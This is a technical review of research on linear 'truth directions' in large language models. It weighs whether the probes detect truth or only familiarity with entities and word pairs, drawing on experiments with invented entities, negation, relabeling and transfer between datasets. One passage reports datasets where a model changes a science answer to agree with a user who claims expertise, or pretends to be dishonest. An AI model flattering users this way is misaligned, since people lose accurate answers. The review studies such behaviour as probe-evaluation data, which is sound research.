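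In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compute a "knowledge direction" in Llama-3.3-70B. It is the average activation for 60 questions that the model can answer minus the average for 60 that nobody can answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. A place can be familiar even if nobody recorded the detail, so this direction concerns answerable questions rather than recognized names. It also can't separate knowledge from truth, because they followed every question with the same prewritten reply from the model, "I do not know the answer", which is false exactly when the model knows the answer.

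Indirect evidence can support two conclusions. Familiarity and truth may share a direction, so that familiarity alone changes a truth probe's score. Or the truth signal may merely be weaker for entities that the model hardly knows.

### Statements about invented entities

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested truth probes on statements they call "neither", meaning that the model contains too little support for either the statement or its negation. They built datasets about cities, medicines and word meanings, each with affirmative and negated statements. The city dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". In these statements both the city and the country are invented, so the subject and the object are both less familiar than in the true and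 false statements.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the probes, including Marks and Tegmark's difference of means, were trained only to separate true from false statements. To let these probes abstain, they added conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least a chosen share of the time. If the set held one label, they took that label as the verdict, and if it held both or none, they counted the verdict as "neither".

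The two-way probes often confidently placed statements about invented entities among the true or the false ones instead of abstaining. Training on two classes doesn't determine where a third kind of statement will fall. If statements about invented entities carry no truth signal, a probe that detected only truth would score them about halfway between true and false, where conformal prediction might identify them. A probe that also detected familiarity, or anything else that distinguishes invented words, such as their spelling, could move most of them out of this middle region to the same side. But unrelated variation along the probe's direction could also scatter them to both sides. The failure is therefore compatible with a direction shared by truth and familiarity but isn't good evidence for one.

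Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, uses three probes, one for each class against the other two, and converts their scores into probabilities. It also uses every token of the statement instead of only the last one. It separated the three classes better than the two-way probes did and transferred better to other topics.

They conclude from these probes that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one axis. Opposite directions would have a cosine of −1, but the probes for true and false statements were clearly less opposed than that. Their effective rank, which measures how many independent directions they span, was 1.93 out of a possible 2.

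However, familiarity could produce this result even if truth and falsehood were exact opposites, because both probes also have to reject the invented entities. Suppose that the average activation is *kf + t* for true statements, *kf − t* for false ones and zero for invented ones, with *f* and *t* again the perpendicular directions for familiarity and truth. With classes of equal size, the difference of means between true statements and all others is

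$$(kf + t) - \tfrac{1}{2}(kf - t) = \tfrac{k}{2} f + \tfrac{3}{2} t$$

For false statements it is (*k*/2)*f* − (3/2)*t*, and the cosine between the two is

$$\frac{k^2 - 9}{k^2 + 9}$$

This is −1 if familiarity makes no difference (*k* = 0) and 0 if *k* = 3. The exact values would differ for the probes in sAwMIL, which are support vector machines, a different kind of linear classifier. But adding invented entities to a truth dataset can build familiarity into the probes for both true and false statements. Such an overlap would come from the training data and wouldn't show how the model represents truth.

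Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the models at the end of unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is located in". They compared how much steering changed the probability of the correct ending with how much it changed the probability of a random sequence of the same length. The standardized effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's direction for true statements and 0.155 for the difference-of-means direction. But anything that improves the model's recall of facts about Riga would also make "Latvia" more likely relative to random words. A familiarity component could therefore account for some of the effect, and the experiment doesn't settle how familiarity and truth are related.

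### Relabeling unfamiliar statements as true

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues extended these datasets with statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They also added a second group of invented names, spelled like names from fiction rather than real names. They tested 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters.

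For each model, Dies and colleagues first trained an sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from false statements, fiction, both groups of invented names, and random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations. They then relabeled one of the other groups as true, for example statements like "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and retrained the probe. They tested both probes on true statements held out from training. Their main measure was the retraction rate, the share of true statements classified as true by the first probe but not by the second, out of all those the first classified as true.

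Relabeling the invented names changed few of these verdicts. The median retraction rate across models was below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word definitions. The table uses counts summed over all 21 models. "Lost" is the retraction rate, and "gained" is the share of the first probe's rejected true statements that the second probe accepted.

| Group relabeled as true | Cities: lost | Cities: gained | Medicines: lost | Medicines: gained | Definitions: lost | Definitions: gained |
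|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 63% | 3.0% | 52% | 5.1% | 60% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 44% | 3.1% | 23% | 5.7% | 32% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 40% | 1.9% | 37% | 5.1% | 45% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 14% | 3.1% | 14% | 4.8% | 21% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements generally disturb verdicts more than familiar ones from fiction, but the probe results support this only weakly. For cities, relabeling fictional statements led to more than twice as many retractions as relabeling statements with invented names. For medicines and definitions, random vectors caused about as many retractions as invented names did. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the effects on probes are small and that the order of the groups varies.

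The low retraction rates also don't show that the truth signal is independent of familiarity. Relabeling turns negative examples into positive ones, which makes the probe more likely to classify a statement as true. A probe that classified every statement as true would have no retractions. Dies and colleagues measured changes only for true statements, so their results don't show how many false statements the new probes also classified as true.

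After Dies and colleagues relabeled the invented names spelled like real ones, the probes accepted more than half of the true statements they had previously rejected. One explanation is that the original probes had learned to reject unfamiliar names in general, including the obscure real names in some true statements. The training labels would then have created a direction shared by truth and familiarity. But relabeling invented names spelled like fictional ones had a much smaller effect, although both kinds are about equally unfamiliar to the models. The number of relabeled examples can't explain this difference for medicines, because each group contains 1,000 statements. Similarity in spelling to real names may therefore matter more than familiarity.

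The difference-of-means probe was much less stable. Relabeling invented names that resemble real ones made it reclassify 9% of true city statements, 6% of true medicine statements and 13% of true definitions as not true. Relabeling random vectors instead raised these rates to 40%, 54% and 79%. Dies and colleagues attribute the instability to the probe's reliance on class averages, which shift when a whole group moves from one class to the other, so the result reflects the probe more than the model.

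Relabeling tests whether a linear probe can classify a new group of statements as true while still classifying as true the true statements it already got right. It doesn't test whether making an entity more familiar changes a truth score, so it isn't evidence that truth and familiarity share a direction or that truth scores depend on familiarity.

Dies and colleagues also tested the models' answers by putting 100 statements from one group into the prompt and then asking whether a new statement was true, false or neither. With invented names in the prompt, the models often retracted true statements, meaning they stopped calling them true. The median retraction rates were 0.51 and 0.53 for cities and 0.49 and 0.67 for definitions, depending on how the names were spelled. The rates were lower with statements from fiction, at 0.27 and 0.34.

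A move from "true" to "neither" counts as a retraction, so a long list of meaningless statements could cause retractions just by making "neither" seem a more suitable answer. The order of the groups stayed much the same when Dies and colleagues used shorter lists or compared the results with prompts that contained true statements, so the kind of statement in the list matters, not just the presence of a list. But the experiment doesn't measure activations, so it provides no evidence about directions in the model.

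The retracted statements hint at a dependence on familiarity. Dies and colleagues grouped the statements by their activations and had Claude Sonnet 4 describe what each group had in common. Rare or obscure concepts, such as the words "nard" and "ptomaine", were a theme in 15 of the 21 models. However, the instructions told Claude to look for rarity and familiarity, among other things, so it may have found this theme too readily.

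### Are true statements more familiar than false ones?

Dies and colleagues' estimate of a statement's familiarity is the average probability of the tokens *O(s)* in its key words:

$$\mathrm{Fam}(s) = \frac{1}{|O(s)|}\sum_{t_i \in O(s)} p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where each term is the probability of a token given all the text before it.

Llama 3.3 70B's nearly equal scores for true and false city statements are typical of the 21 models. True statements average higher in 17 models, but never by more than 0.02, and false statements average higher in three. In contrast, invented names average between 0.018 and 0.027 in every model, about a tenth of the average for real names.

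Negation may help explain why true and false statements are so close. A model should give "Japan" a much higher probability than "Peru" after *The city of Tokyo is in*, but about half of the statements are negated, and in those the likely ending makes the statement false. If the averages include both forms, the difference largely cancels. A model can also easily predict the later tokens of a familiar name from the earlier ones, regardless of the claim. The measure therefore reflects how familiar the words are to the model more than the probability the model assigns to the claim.

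A probe trained only on the true and false city statements can gain little from how familiar the words are. If it still separates the true statements from the false ones, that is evidence for a truth signal distinct from familiarity.

### Evidence for a distinct truth signal

Marks and Tegmark's city statements control for the familiarity of the subject even better, because every city appears in one true and one false statement. A probe might still learn from the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this with a classifier that used only n-grams. Its accuracy was close to chance (0.5) on most truth datasets.

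The comparison is most convincing when the test topic differs from the training topic. When trained on statements about which number is larger or smaller and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the n-gram classifier had an accuracy of 0.49, while the published probes for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models reached 0.97. Neither wording nor the familiarity of particular numbers can explain this result.

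Probes trained on "larger than" statements alone did much worse when tested on "smaller than" statements. The n-gram classifier got every answer wrong, as expected if it had learned to call a statement true when its first number is bigger. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.07 and the 70-billion-parameter model's probe 0.55. So even with a balanced dataset, if all the statements have the same form, a probe can learn a feature that matches truth only for that form.

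*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used a different control, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Four kinds of probe separated true from false statements about animals perfectly in the trained model, but their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 in the random one. The probes therefore depend on something the model learned in training. This could be familiarity, since random weights encode no familiarity with names either, so the control doesn't separate truth from familiarity.

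Negated statements are a stricter test because they separate truth from the association between subject and object. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, using true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated form. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones.

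The truth direction from affirmative statements and the one from negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. In the simple model with a truth signal of strength *T* and an association signal of strength *A*, this value gives

$$\frac{A}{T} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.415}{1 - 0.415}} \approx 1.6$$

Association was therefore the stronger signal, but adding the two directions cancels the association signal. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on unseen negated facts, so even this small model has a truth signal that association can't explain.

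Following Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, Vicidomini attributes the sign change to polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. They define the polarity direction as the truth direction from affirmative statements minus the one from negated statements. In the simple model, this subtraction cancels truth and leaves 4*Aa*, where *a* is the association direction. "Polarity" and "association" can therefore refer to the same difference in the activations. That difference could mark words that often occur together, or the truth of the claim before the model processes "not".

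The balance between the two signals changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in layer 7, compared with about 10% for the direction that works for both kinds of sentence. By the middle layers, the second direction was stronger. A truth probe from an early layer is therefore more likely to detect familiar pairs of words than one from a middle layer.

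Together, the balanced datasets and the negation tests are good evidence for a signal that is neither entity familiarity nor association. Cheang and colleagues found that their probes only weakly detected errors about familiar people, but this doesn't contradict the evidence, because their probes used activations from before the answer, while the probes in these tests used activations from the end of a complete statement. The negation tests also suggest that a carelessly trained truth probe will detect familiar pairs. In that case, truth and familiarity probes share a direction, but the familiarity is of pairs rather than single entities.

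### Transfer across topics and its failures

A probe that mainly detects recognized names should not work on statements that contain no names. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built datasets covering five types of truth, namely definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Most have about 1,200 statements, half of them true. A logical truth may have only placeholders in place of names ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"), while fictional truths are about characters such as Frodo.

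In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe for each of the five types of truth had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and also worked well on the others. Recognizing names can't explain transfer to or from logic, so these results favor a more general truth signal. However, another language model wrote most of the true and false statements, and the probes may partly be detecting how natural a claim sounds. None of the datasets varied how familiar the entities were, so the results don't show whether the signal weakens for obscure entities.

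The transfer to fiction also makes it unclear what "truth" means here. Dies and colleagues label all statements from fiction "neither", whereas Ying and colleagues count a statement as true if it's true within the story. A probe that works for both the real world and fiction may detect whether a claim agrees with what the model has read, in which case it wouldn't apply to entities the model has never read about.

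Almost all the probes failed on two datasets. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. Probes trained on other datasets had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on these two.

The failure on pretended dishonesty is partly due to the labels. Every true statement in that dataset counts as a lie, so a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on this dataset and tested it on ordinary statements, its AUROC was about 0.28. The probe tended to treat true statements as lies, as if it had partly learned factual truth with the sign reversed. Neither this failure nor the one on flattering answers seems to involve familiarity.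 The paired examples of flattering answers share the same question and user biography, and differ only in which answer the user prefers and how the model then answers.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't rule out a common truth direction, since a probe trained on one dataset may miss it. This limits what earlier negative results show. Brzezinka reports that Orgad and colleagues found that information about truthfulness is concentrated at the tokens of the exact answer, but that their probes did not generalize across datasets.

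*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) attributes such failures to geometry. It builds a correctness direction for each task from 50 labeled examples and finds that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles. But the ordinary cosine between two probes' directions is a poor guide to how well the probes transfer. Ying and colleagues found that it explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a cosine weighted by the activations' covariance, which reflects how closely the two probes' scores agree, explained 98%. The activations effectively vary along fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions, so differences between probes in the remaining dimensions lower the ordinary cosine but hardly affect the scores. Comparisons of familiarity with truth should therefore use the weighted cosine.

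A model may also have no single truth direction to compare with a familiarity direction. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. Each of the first five directions worked across all domains, although they were at right angles to one another. After removing four of them, they still found directions that each worked for only one domain. A familiarity direction could be at right angles to one of these truth directions and overlap with another.

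The contrast with familiarity probes is some evidence against the idea that correctness probes detect little besides familiarity. Brzezinka's familiarity probes transferred well between athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A correctness probe that relied on familiarity should also transfer well wherever the model knows some entities better than others. But these results come from different models and tasks, and nobody seems to have compared how well the two kinds of probe transfer on the same questions.

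### Facts the model may not know

None of these results shows how truth probes perform when the model lacks the fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that researchers label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false even for a model that may never have read about Bissau.

Vicidomini compared 45 pairs of true and false statements about facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B knows, such as capitals and chemical symbols, with 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. The model correctly completed 32% of 200 CounterFact prompts. He measured how well a single direction and a full logistic-regression probe separated true from false statements.

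| Dataset | Single direction, AUROC | Full probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The lower scores on CounterFact are about what one would expect if the truth signal existed only for known facts. If a probe separates true from false perfectly for a share *p* of the facts and gives every other statement a score of zero, its AUROC is

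$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2$$

With *p* = 0.32 this is 0.77, close to the single direction's 0.792. The full probe's 0.854 would require a share of 0.46. This is possible, because the model may know some facts that it didn't produce in its eight-token answer.

But the agreement is weak evidence, because the two datasets also differ in topic, wording and size. Such differences can matter a lot. In the last row, mixing CounterFact with TruthfulQA, another set of true and false claims, lowered the single direction's score by a further 0.154 but hardly affected the full probe. Vicidomini attributes the drop to the variety of the material rather than to missing knowledge. He also suggests that truth spreads over more directions when the model has less knowledge, because the gap between the single direction and the full probe grew from 0.051 to 0.062. But there were only 45 pairs of known facts,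 so a change that small could easily be due to chance.

The result hints at dependence without a shared direction, but it concerns knowledge of facts rather than recognition of names. Splitting the CounterFact pairs into those the model can complete and those it can't would test this dependence without changing the dataset.

The opposite case is a claim that is familiar but false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black scored false claims that people once believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average of true ones. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, these claims scored 0.43. The training had raised the score by only 0.05, so the original model's score was about 0.38. The same calculation gives about 0.32 for the original Qwen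 3 8B.

These old beliefs therefore seem to score higher than typical falsehoods but well below true statements that people of the time also accepted, which scored 0.86 in the trained Llama model. This result could come from a probe that mostly detects truth but is also affected by a claim's familiarity, or from one that detects how scientific or plausible a claim sounds. Testing the original model on the old beliefs and on equally plausible falsehoods that nobody ever believed would help distinguish these explanations.
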